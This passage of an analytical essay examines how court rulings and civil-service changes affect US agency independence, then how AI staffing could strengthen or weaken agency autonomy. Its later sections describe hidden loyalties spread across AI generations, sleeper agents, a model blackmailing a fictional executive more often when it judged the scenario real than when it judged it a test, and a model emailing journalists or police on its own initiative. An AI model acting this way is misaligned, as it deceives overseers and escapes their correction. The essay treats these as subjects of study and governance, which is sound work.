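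Whether independence is justified depends largely on how well a presidential election can control an agency. Voters get one vote for president every four years, and they base it on the economy, war, abortion and much else. Someone who likes the president's foreign policy but dislikes his FTC can't vote on the two separately, and a president in his second term can't run again. Still, the same voter has even less influence over a commissioner whom a previous president appointed. Roberts's argument is therefore stronger for broad policy questions, which a president can campaign on, than for individual cases, where a president may be tempted to help a friend or punish an enemy.

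Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about that temptation. Congress gave the independent agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought no president would control them. The Court has now ended their independence but left them those powers. Gorsuch imagined a company that offends the White House and then faces, in turn, the communications regulator, a new FTC rule and a hearing before the workplace safety agency. He asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power if it had expected this, and whether it could realistically respond.

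Congress would find it hard to take the powers back, because it would need a new statute, which a president who wants to keep them can veto. The bargain that created an agency like the FTC gave something to both supporters and opponents in Congress, but the ruling leaves the agency's powers in place without its independence.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continued. According to the ruling, the dispute began on August 20, 2025, when Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, posted a letter accusing Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump demanded her resignation online less than half an hour later and announced her dismissal within the week, the first time a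 president had tried to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor.

By law, a president may remove a governor only "for cause". The government said the president alone could decide what counted as cause. Roberts answered that this would turn the protection into "little more than at-will employment". He didn't define cause exactly, but said it had to be substantial and show that the governor was unfit for the job. It couldn't be an excuse to appoint someone more agreeable. Otherwise, a president might use any past mistake to threaten a governor before a vote on interest rates.

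The ruling itself rested on the narrower point that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding, and a social media post gave her none of these. The Court didn't decide whether the accusation was true. Trump can try again with a proper procedure, and Cook can then go back to court.

Justice Clarence Thomas thought the Federal Reserve's removal protection was unconstitutional for the same reasons as the FTC's. Roberts replied that the First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered to private shareholders, and that the president appointed only five of the 25 directors of its successor. The founders had feared that even a suspicion of political influence would ruin a bank's credit. Roberts thought the Federal Reserve continued this tradition, although it is far more powerful than those banks were.

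This explains why the Federal Reserve might be an exception, but the accountability argument still applies to it. Voters can't dismiss a governor who causes a recession, just as they couldn't dismiss a commissioner who sued the wrong company. Kagan had raised the problem in a 2025 dissent, when the majority said that its reasoning about other agencies didn't extend to the Federal Reserve. She wrote that the Federal Reserve's independence had the same constitutional basis as theirs, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025).

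The economic case for treating the Federal Reserve differently is stronger than the historical one. Politicians have a clear temptation to accept inflation for short-term gain, there is evidence that independence helps, and anyone can see the results. These arguments are weaker for the FTC, whose task of stopping "unfair" practices leaves more room for political judgment. But a judge who relied on the economic case would be deciding which agencies deserve independence, a choice that normally belongs to Congress. The Court also warned that its approval of the Federal Reserve's independence might not extend to new regulatory powers far from monetary policy, so Congress probably can't protect other regulators by moving them into the Federal Reserve.

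### Career staff

Civil service tenure covers most of the federal workforce, while for-cause protection covered a few dozen boards. Congress began to replace patronage with competitive examinations in 1883, after a man who had been refused a government job killed President Garfield. A 1912 law allowed dismissal only for reasons that would make the service more efficient, and later laws added appeals.

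Those protections have an exception for jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". In October 2020 Trump used this exception to create Schedule F, a category of career jobs with fewer protections, which President Biden soon abolished. Trump revived the idea on the first day of his second term as Schedule Policy/Career. The president decides which jobs to move into this category, and National Law Review's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees* reports an official estimate that it would cover about 50,000 of 2.1 million federal employees.

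The government's personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026. It had received more than 40,000 comments, about 94 percent of them opposed, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). Commenters are not a representative sample, so this figure shows the strength of the opponents' feelings more than it shows public opinion.

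In June Trump moved about 8,000 jobs into the new Schedule Policy/Career category, and agencies had a week to carry out the order. Federal News Network's *OPM details changes for federal employees in Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) reports that managers can now dismiss these employees in one step, with no advance notice or improvement plan. The employees can't appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board or challenge their reclassification. They can still sue over discrimination or retaliation, but their own agencies now handle whistleblower retaliation complaints instead of the Office of Special Counsel. Several organisations are suing to stop the policy.

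Only about a sixth of the estimated 50,000 jobs had moved by then, and the number seemed likely to grow. *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reported that in August the department was looking for more jobs to convert. *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (Wagner, 2026) found that the administration had published little about which jobs it had moved. In October, *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) described another category, Schedule G, for political appointees.

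Scott Kupor, who heads the personnel office, says most civil servants carry out the law faithfully but some resist or delay a president's policies because they expect no consequences. FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* notes that he gave no evidence that officials pursue policies of their own. It also quotes Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, who fears the administration will replace experts with supporters who do whatever the president asks.

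Kupor's claim has some indirect support. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), by Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, matched federal personnel records with voter registrations and compared the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other party. Cost overruns were about 8 percent higher under presidents of the other party. The researchers thought the most likely cause was low morale, which is different from deliberate resistance, and it is hard to see how fear of dismissal would improve morale.

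The courts haven't settled how far the president's power to fire officials reaches. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says the FTC ruling doesn't directly address civil servants but gives the government an argument for removing their protections too. If the Supreme Court accepted that argument, Congress could no longer give civil servants those protections.

### Telling insulation from escape

Supporters of presidential control and supporters of independence both appeal to elections. The first group says that the president is the only official the whole country elects to run the executive branch. The second says that elected legislators voted to make these agencies independent, usually with a president's signature, so a president who dismisses a protected official is overriding that vote.

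The second argument gets weaker with age. The Congress that protected FTC commissioners sat in 1914. Later Congresses have not repealed the protection, though a president would gladly have signed the bill. That suggests some continuing consent, but only weakly, because most bills fail for lack of time or because a minority in the Senate blocks them.

An agency's independence is easier to justify if legislators knew what they were granting, if a later legislature can take it back with an ordinary law, and if outsiders can check whether the agency is doing its job.

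| | Did legislators knowingly grant it? | Could an ordinary law end it? | Could outsiders check the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Yes | Yes | Mostly; inflation is public, but its causes are disputed |
| FTC before June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly; its cases are public, but its goal is vague |
| Triborough under Robert Moses | Doubtful, if Caro is right about the amendments | Not without satisfying the bondholders | Partly; the bridges were easier to judge than the finances |
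| FBI under Hoover | No | Yes, in principle | No |

Congress could have given Hoover a fixed term or put the Bureau under a statutory charter at any time in his 48 years as director, but the power to pass a law is not enough if legislators are afraid to use it or don't know they need to. An agency made independent by law can escape elected control in the same way. If the Federal Reserve hid its decisions or kept files on senators, the law protecting its governors would still be legitimate, but it would make the agency much harder to bring back under control.

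## Which sources of agency autonomy would AI staffing strengthen, and which would it remove?

AI staffing means having AI systems do the work of civil servants, analysts or officers, including making decisions. Rules about tenure and dismissal matter only while people do an agency's work. AI staffing could affect all seven sources of autonomy, but no agency has yet taken it far enough to show how, so much of the case rests on argument.

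### How far AI staffing has gone

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, published a list of their AI uses in April 2026. The list has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts only about half of them, 1,818, as deployed or on trial. Most of the others hadn't started, and 314 had ended, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial rebuild of OMB's file.

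The growth since 2024 is also hard to interpret. Government Executive's figures show the total doubling, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) starts from a larger count for 2024 and finds a 69 percent rise. NASA's entries alone rose from 18 to 425. NASA said it had changed what it reported, not how much AI it used, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

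OMB's "high-impact" label is the closest official measure of AI decision-making. It covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects, as *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains. Agencies gave the label to 445 uses, or 12.3 percent. Nearly half of these are at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where they include summaries of clinical data and a call-centre voicebot. OMB doesn't count the decisions that AI makes alone, but there are probably far fewer than 445 uses would suggest, because a summary can influence a doctor without replacing one.

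The label can also miss software that influences decisions. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies downgraded 32 uses from the riskier category, including software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, they said AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. But software that ranks tips may determine which ones an FBI agent reads first.

The biggest gap is that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which have the worst history of escaping elected control, don't have to report their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify that they use ordinary commercial AI products instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. The FBI did report 50 uses, nine of them high-impact, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

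### Secrecy and superior information

The CIA officers who secretly opened mail had to handle each letter. AI staff could read and cross-reference every message an agency collects, and so could know far more than any overseer. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses video, where 20 people with AI do work that used to take 2,000, although this is only one task and it is well suited to automation.

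AI could also make an agency's reasons harder to find. Rozenshtein uses the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for official secrecy surrounding an AI system whose choices even its designers can't fully explain. A senator who got past the secrecy might still not learn why the system had picked a particular person to watch. Wuttke and colleagues point out that the principal's usual shortage of information gets worse even if the system has no interests of its own to hide.

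But software can record every file it opens and every instruction it receives. Nobody kept such a record when CIA officers smuggled letters out of a San Francisco post office in their bags. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that AI can make agencies easier to inspect, but only if somebody designs it to. A digital system doesn't automatically keep the necessary records or protect them from alteration. For example, the FBI's filtering tool for Section 702 data left too few records for the Justice Department to tell whether the searches had followed the rules.

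Good records would make police-patrol oversight much cheaper. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and 1,000 of them break the law. Auditors who read 1,000 decisions at random have only a 63 percent chance of finding a violation. An AI auditor that reads all of them and recognises nine violations in ten will find 900. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful decisions, people will have to check about 10,900 cases to confirm those 900, which is a lot of work but finds far more violations than the random sample would.

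The calculation assumes that the auditors can get the records and that the records show what produced each decision. An AI system can explain an answer with a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached the answer. An agency could also keep the only copy of the records, as the CIA did when it supplied the computers for the Senate's interrogation inquiry.

Fire-alarm oversight depends on people being able to challenge a decision. AI Analytics found that only 16 of the 445 high-impact entries report an established way to appeal. Most entries leave the question blank, which doesn't prove that there is no appeal. Still, Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the safeguard information that OMB requires. If agencies omit this information for uses they publish, secret agencies are unlikely to volunteer it.

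### Leverage over politicians

J. Edgar Hoover kept files on public figures, and their fear of those files helped protect his job. AI staff have no careers or pensions to defend, so they would have no ordinary reason to collect secrets for their own protection.

But AI would make the files much easier to compile. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, then looks for possible crimes. He expects it would find thousands, and that a malicious government could use it against its opponents and spare its allies. The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board began with an accusation about her mortgage documents. A system like the one O'Keefe imagines could run the same check on every official and member of Congress at once.

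The leverage would therefore pass from the staff who keep the files to whoever can search them, perhaps an agency head, a president or a supplier's engineer. A log of who had searched for which senator would help expose misuse, provided that someone outside the agency could read it. This is conjecture about AI, but Hoover's career suggests that files can give leverage over politicians who only suspect that they exist.

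### Outside supporters and suppliers

Seaman Knapp won farmers over by working with them in their fields, and the Army Corps of Engineers relied on the local groups that wanted its dams. Software that processes applications is less likely to earn an agency such loyal supporters, though the agency's leaders still could.

Companies that supply an agency's AI have a stronger motive than most of its clients to defend its budget. According to Brookings, contractors helped build 72 percent of the deployed AI uses for which agencies reported an origin. These suppliers could form one side of an iron triangle, much as barge companies and builders did for the Corps.

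A supplier can also gain power over the agency. The Federal Aviation Administration lacked the staff to take back the checking it had left to Boeing. An agency that replaced its experts with AI would have the same problem with all its work. Wuttke and colleagues call this dependency, because officials can't readily take the work back once the human expertise has gone, even if the system performs badly. Schmitz and Bryson add that a supplier could go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or use the government's dependence to blackmail it.

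The clearest clash so far between the US government and a supplier has gone the other way. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk, and on March 26, 2026, a judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute over that label. Schneier and Sanders (2025) had warned in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that political leaders can pressure AI companies, which also have reasons to seek their favour.

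The order was probably easy to give because Claude appeared only 25 times in the federal inventory. A president would find it much harder to drop a company whose AI ran the pension system.

### Its own money

Robert Moses had revenue from bridge tolls, so the city couldn't discipline him by cutting his budget. Cheap AI staff could weaken the threat of budget cuts even for an agency with no revenue of its own. Suppose an agency pays 1,000 people $150,000 each, or $150 million a year, and AI can do the same work for $15 million. If Congress cut the agency's budget to $75 million, it would have to drop half its work with human staff, but with AI staff it would still have five times what it needs.

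Legislators could respond by cutting the budget to match, but only if they knew the real cost. William Niskanen's highways bureau benefited from the same ignorance. A small secret programme that no longer needed a payroll might also go unnoticed in a large budget. This argument applies only to work that consists of reading, writing and deciding. Oliver North needed money for aircraft and weapons, which AI staff would not have made cheaper.

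AI staff would lack the motives that Niskanen thought made officials want large budgets, but the people in charge of them would not.

### Long tenure and legal protection

Schneier and Sanders describe the civil service as ballast, because a president's orders have little effect until very many people change what they do. They argue that a leader with AI staff could redirect a welfare programme by changing one instruction. The Supreme Court's ruling on FTC commissioners made it easier for presidents to dismiss officials, but AI staffing would make many dismissals unnecessary.

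This is the source of autonomy that AI staffing would most clearly remove, at least for staff. But the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* claims the opposite in its title. Both claims could be true. A president might be able to change the system's instructions in a minute and still be unable to do without the system, because nobody else remembers how to do the work. Changing the instructions would also be little use to a president who didn't know the system was doing something wrong.

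Voters seem to sense a loss of control when government uses AI. In a survey experiment in Britain, Wuttke and colleagues described government services with and without AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the description mentioned that officials couldn't assess the AI's decisions, reverse the delegation or hear challenges, trust and sense of control both fell sharply. The experiment measured feelings about imagined services, so it is weak evidence of how much control voters would actually lose.

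### Principals who disagree

AI staff would not settle a dispute like the one between presidents and congressional committees over the Corps' dams, because AI staff whose designers had told them to follow statutes would also have built the dams.

Someone has to decide in advance whose instructions count for more, and that choice matters most when the principals disagree. In the earlier example, Congress wants policy at 3, the president wants 7 and the law says 5. Human officials who believe in the law may keep policy at 5 despite pressure from the White House, and the disagreement between Congress and the president helps protect them. AI staff that follow the president's wishes would move policy to 7, and the same disagreement would then protect his choice, because Congress couldn't move policy back without overriding his veto.

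Designers may also leave open whether an AI system should put the law or a leader's orders first. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical government that rushes to deploy military robots during a crisis. The government trains them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, and in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

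The speed of AI systems would make this worse. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, an article by legal scholars, points out that AI systems could finish an unlawful action before a court had time to stop it. The victims would then have to sue for damages, which is harder to do against the federal government.

### Staff who obey and keep quiet

FBI agents ran COINTELPRO for about 15 years without any of them exposing it. AI staffing would reduce the number of people who have to stay silent. In the simple leak model, if each person has a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, cutting a secret programme's staff from 100 people to 5 lowers its yearly risk of exposure from 63 percent to 5 percent. Over ten years, exposure is almost certain with 100 people and about 39 percent likely with 5.

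If people talk far less often than that, as COINTELPRO suggests, the programme was already fairly safe from leaks. At one chance in 5,000, the yearly risk of a leak still falls roughly twentyfold, from about 2 percent to 0.1 percent, but Congress would have been unwise to rely on a leak in either case. The model also doesn't account for how much each person can reveal. One insider with access to an AI system's complete records could expose more than Edward Snowden did.

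Staff can resist leaders by refusing orders as well as by leaking. In 2004 Justice Department officials prepared to resign over the Stellarwind surveillance programme, and President Bush changed it. In 2024 South Korean soldiers carried out their orders at the National Assembly half-heartedly. The Lawfare article argues that people resist because they can go to prison, have their own morals and have some legal protection when they refuse to break the law. AI staff would have none of these reasons unless someone designed them to refuse. The article also predicts that government AI will keep secrets by default, so officials may prefer to use it for their most controversial work.

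Forethought is less sure about the default. It expects governments to face pressure to make their AI follow the law and ethical norms, but fears that leaders could overcome that pressure. Neither side has tested its prediction in a working agency.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that AI systems will not always keep quiet about wrongdoing. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model often acted boldly, for instance by emailing journalists or the police, when testers showed it serious wrongdoing, gave it access to computer tools and told it to take initiative. This is little reassurance for elected control, because a system that accuses people on its own judgment may be wrong, and a supplier can train the behaviour away. The tests do show that whether a system keeps quiet depends on choices by the developer and the user.

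### Would AI staff serve the president?

Rozenshtein argues that an AI model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts would make complete presidential control practical for the first time, because one person can't otherwise supervise nearly three million employees. Agencies would use the model to check memos and recommendations. They could also use it to generate a presidential opinion on subjects the president had never thought about, such as labels on organic food.

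Small pieces of this already exist. FedScoop reports that one agency in the Department of Health and Human Services uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, has suggested using AI to keep the government's management consistent with "presidential intent". The two tools compare documents with written orders, which is far from predicting what a president would think.

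A president might not control such a model as well as he believed. Rozenshtein suggests keeping it accurate by periodically checking a few of its decisions with the president. But if it made a million decisions and 5,000 departed from his wishes, a president who reviewed 100 at random would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no mistakes.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects the larger change to come from information moving up to the president. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on every department's data and advises the president directly. The model would weaken the information advantage that officials have over the people who direct them. It could also flatter the president or repeat errors to him, and he would have fewer independent advisers to notice.

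Whether any of this counts as escape from elected control depends on which elected officials are meant. Chief Justice John Roberts argued in the FTC case that voters should be able to blame one president. That argument seems to favour an AI workforce that carries out the president's wishes exactly. Rozenshtein accepts that this follows from the Court's reasoning, but treats it as an objection to the reasoning because he thinks resistance by officials protects the country from tyranny.

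History only partly supports him. Hoover's resistance stopped the Huston Plan, but he also kept the detention list that Attorney General Francis Biddle had ordered him to abolish. The stronger argument is that AI staff loyal to the president would weaken congressional oversight. Officials at the CIA and the Pentagon objected to the arms sales to Iran, and North needed powerful backing to get past them. With such AI staff, North would have met less resistance, and Congress would have had fewer witnesses to question.

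### Or whoever builds it, or nobody?

AI staff could secretly serve someone other than the government they appear to work for. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI, then orders it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until armies and ministries are using systems that have it. No human employee needs to know. By comparison, Licio Gelli had to recruit Italian officials to his P2 lodge one at a time and keep a list of them, which the police found.

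Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it, so the basic idea works in a laboratory. The rest of the scenario requires much more capable AI than existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, and governments that deploy it in their most important institutions. Buying from several independent suppliers would make the plan harder to carry out.

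The third possibility is that AI staff serve nobody, because their makers failed to give them the intended aims. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that getting AI agents to reliably do what their principals intend is an unsolved problem.

In a human workforce, people's odd preferences differ and partly cancel out. Schmitz and Bryson fear that AI would reduce this variety, and with it an agency's ability to question bad instructions. Suppose 20 agencies each have a 5 percent chance of ending up with staff who share a harmful preference. If the chances are independent, on average one agency will have the problem, and the others may notice. If all 20 use the same AI model, there is a 95 percent chance that none has the problem and a 5 percent chance that all do. The average is the same, but if the shared model has the harmful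 preference, no unaffected agency is left to raise the alarm. However, one repair can fix every copy of a shared model.

The first signs of a shared fault like this would probably come from tests, and test results may not carry over to agencies. Suppose many copies of one AI model, during a test of their hacking ability, attacked computers outside their assignment. An agency that planned to use the model would have reason to worry, because nobody had ordered the attacks.

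The test would still be weak evidence about ordinary government work. People who test hacking ability ask the model for attacks and often remove its safeguards. An AI agent that processes pension claims has a different task and fewer tools. Developers can also correct a fault before an agency uses the model.

Tests can mislead in the other direction too. If AI systems behave better when they recognise a test, an agency's checks before deployment will make them look safer than they are. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only about 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Agencies would also use AI for years, on secret work, with fewer specialists watching.

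### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban AI by default from the government work most open to abuse, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence. To use a particular system for this work, the president would submit a description to Congress covering the system, its test results, its safeguards and who could operate it. Congress could approve it by passing an ordinary law. Narrow AI tools and early testing would have permission in advance. Officials who deliberately broke the ban could face criminal penalties.

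He reasons that the Senate confirms only the people at the top of a department because it can't examine everyone. If a few AI systems did most of the department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of secretary.

The proposal would change who gains from a deadlock. An agency can now deploy AI and keep using it as long as the president is willing to veto any bill to stop it. Under O'Keefe's rule, the AI could not start work until Congress agreed. Congress used the same kind of device to close military bases.

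O'Keefe accepts that a divided and unpopular Congress might block useful systems and would need its own technical office to judge them. A bigger obstacle is passing the ban, because a president can veto limits on his own power, as Rozenshtein notes. The executive branch could also describe a system already in use as a test, or keep its uses of AI secret. Congress also knowingly approved some of the worst arrangements in this history, including the Emergency Detention Act of 1950.

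### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should use only AI agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their principals tell them to. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their principal. The proposal puts the constitution and the central parts of criminal law first, and doesn't require perfect obedience to every rule.

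A law-following AI system would have helped in some of the historical cases more than others. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal, so the system should have refused to help. The bulk collection of telephone records and Stellarwind are harder cases, because a court had secretly approved the first and President Bush's lawyers had a legal theory for the second. An AI system that accepted the government's own lawyers as the final authority would have gone along with both. One that overruled them would take a large decision away from elected leaders and judges. Following the law would not have prevented the Corps' wasteful dams, because building them didn't require breaking any law.

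Critics at the 2025 workshop said that designers would have to choose between reading a law literally and reading it for its purpose. They also said that perfect compliance may go further than legislators wanted, because legislators expected officials to enforce some rules only sometimes. Existing tests of legal reasoning have weaknesses too, they said, since law varies between jurisdictions and experts disagree about what a good legal argument is. O'Keefe concedes that a clever system could find loopholes, which are legal by definition, and this is one reason he also wants Congress to examine each system.

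### Automatic reports to Congress

The Lawfare article suggests researching whether government AI could send regular updates to congressional committees, comply with subpoenas automatically or report serious wrongdoing by itself. The idea is attractive because it addresses both agency secrecy and staff who stay silent. The FBI once told an inspector general that keeping a spreadsheet of requests for sensitive searches would take more resources, but software could keep one at almost no cost.

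Someone would still have to read the reports and act on them. The intelligence committees knew about the collection of telephone records for years, but secrecy rules kept worried members from explaining it to the public. False alarms could also make the important cases hard to find. The executive branch would run the reporting system, so it could change what counted as serious or switch the reports off. A second system under Congress's control could check for gaps, but presidents would probably object that it exposed confidential advice.

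| Source of autonomy | Likely direction under AI staffing | What could change the direction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and superior information | Stronger | Complete records that overseers can get and understand | Missing safeguards and records in current systems; otherwise argument |
| Leverage over politicians | Weaker for staff, stronger for whoever can search the data | Outside checks on searches | Conjecture |
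| Outside supporters | Suppliers gain influence | Several suppliers; experts inside the agency | Contractors' large share of deployed uses |
| Its own money | Stronger, if AI makes the work much cheaper | Budgets that follow the real cost | One Pentagon example; otherwise conjecture |
| Long tenure or legal protection | Mostly removed for staff, but the system may become hard to replace | Keeping people who can do the work | Argument |
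| Principals who disagree | Still present, but more useful to the president | A ban that lasts until Congress approves a system | A simple model |
| Staff who obey and keep quiet | Stronger | AI that refuses or reports unlawful orders | The leak model; laboratory tests that may not carry over |
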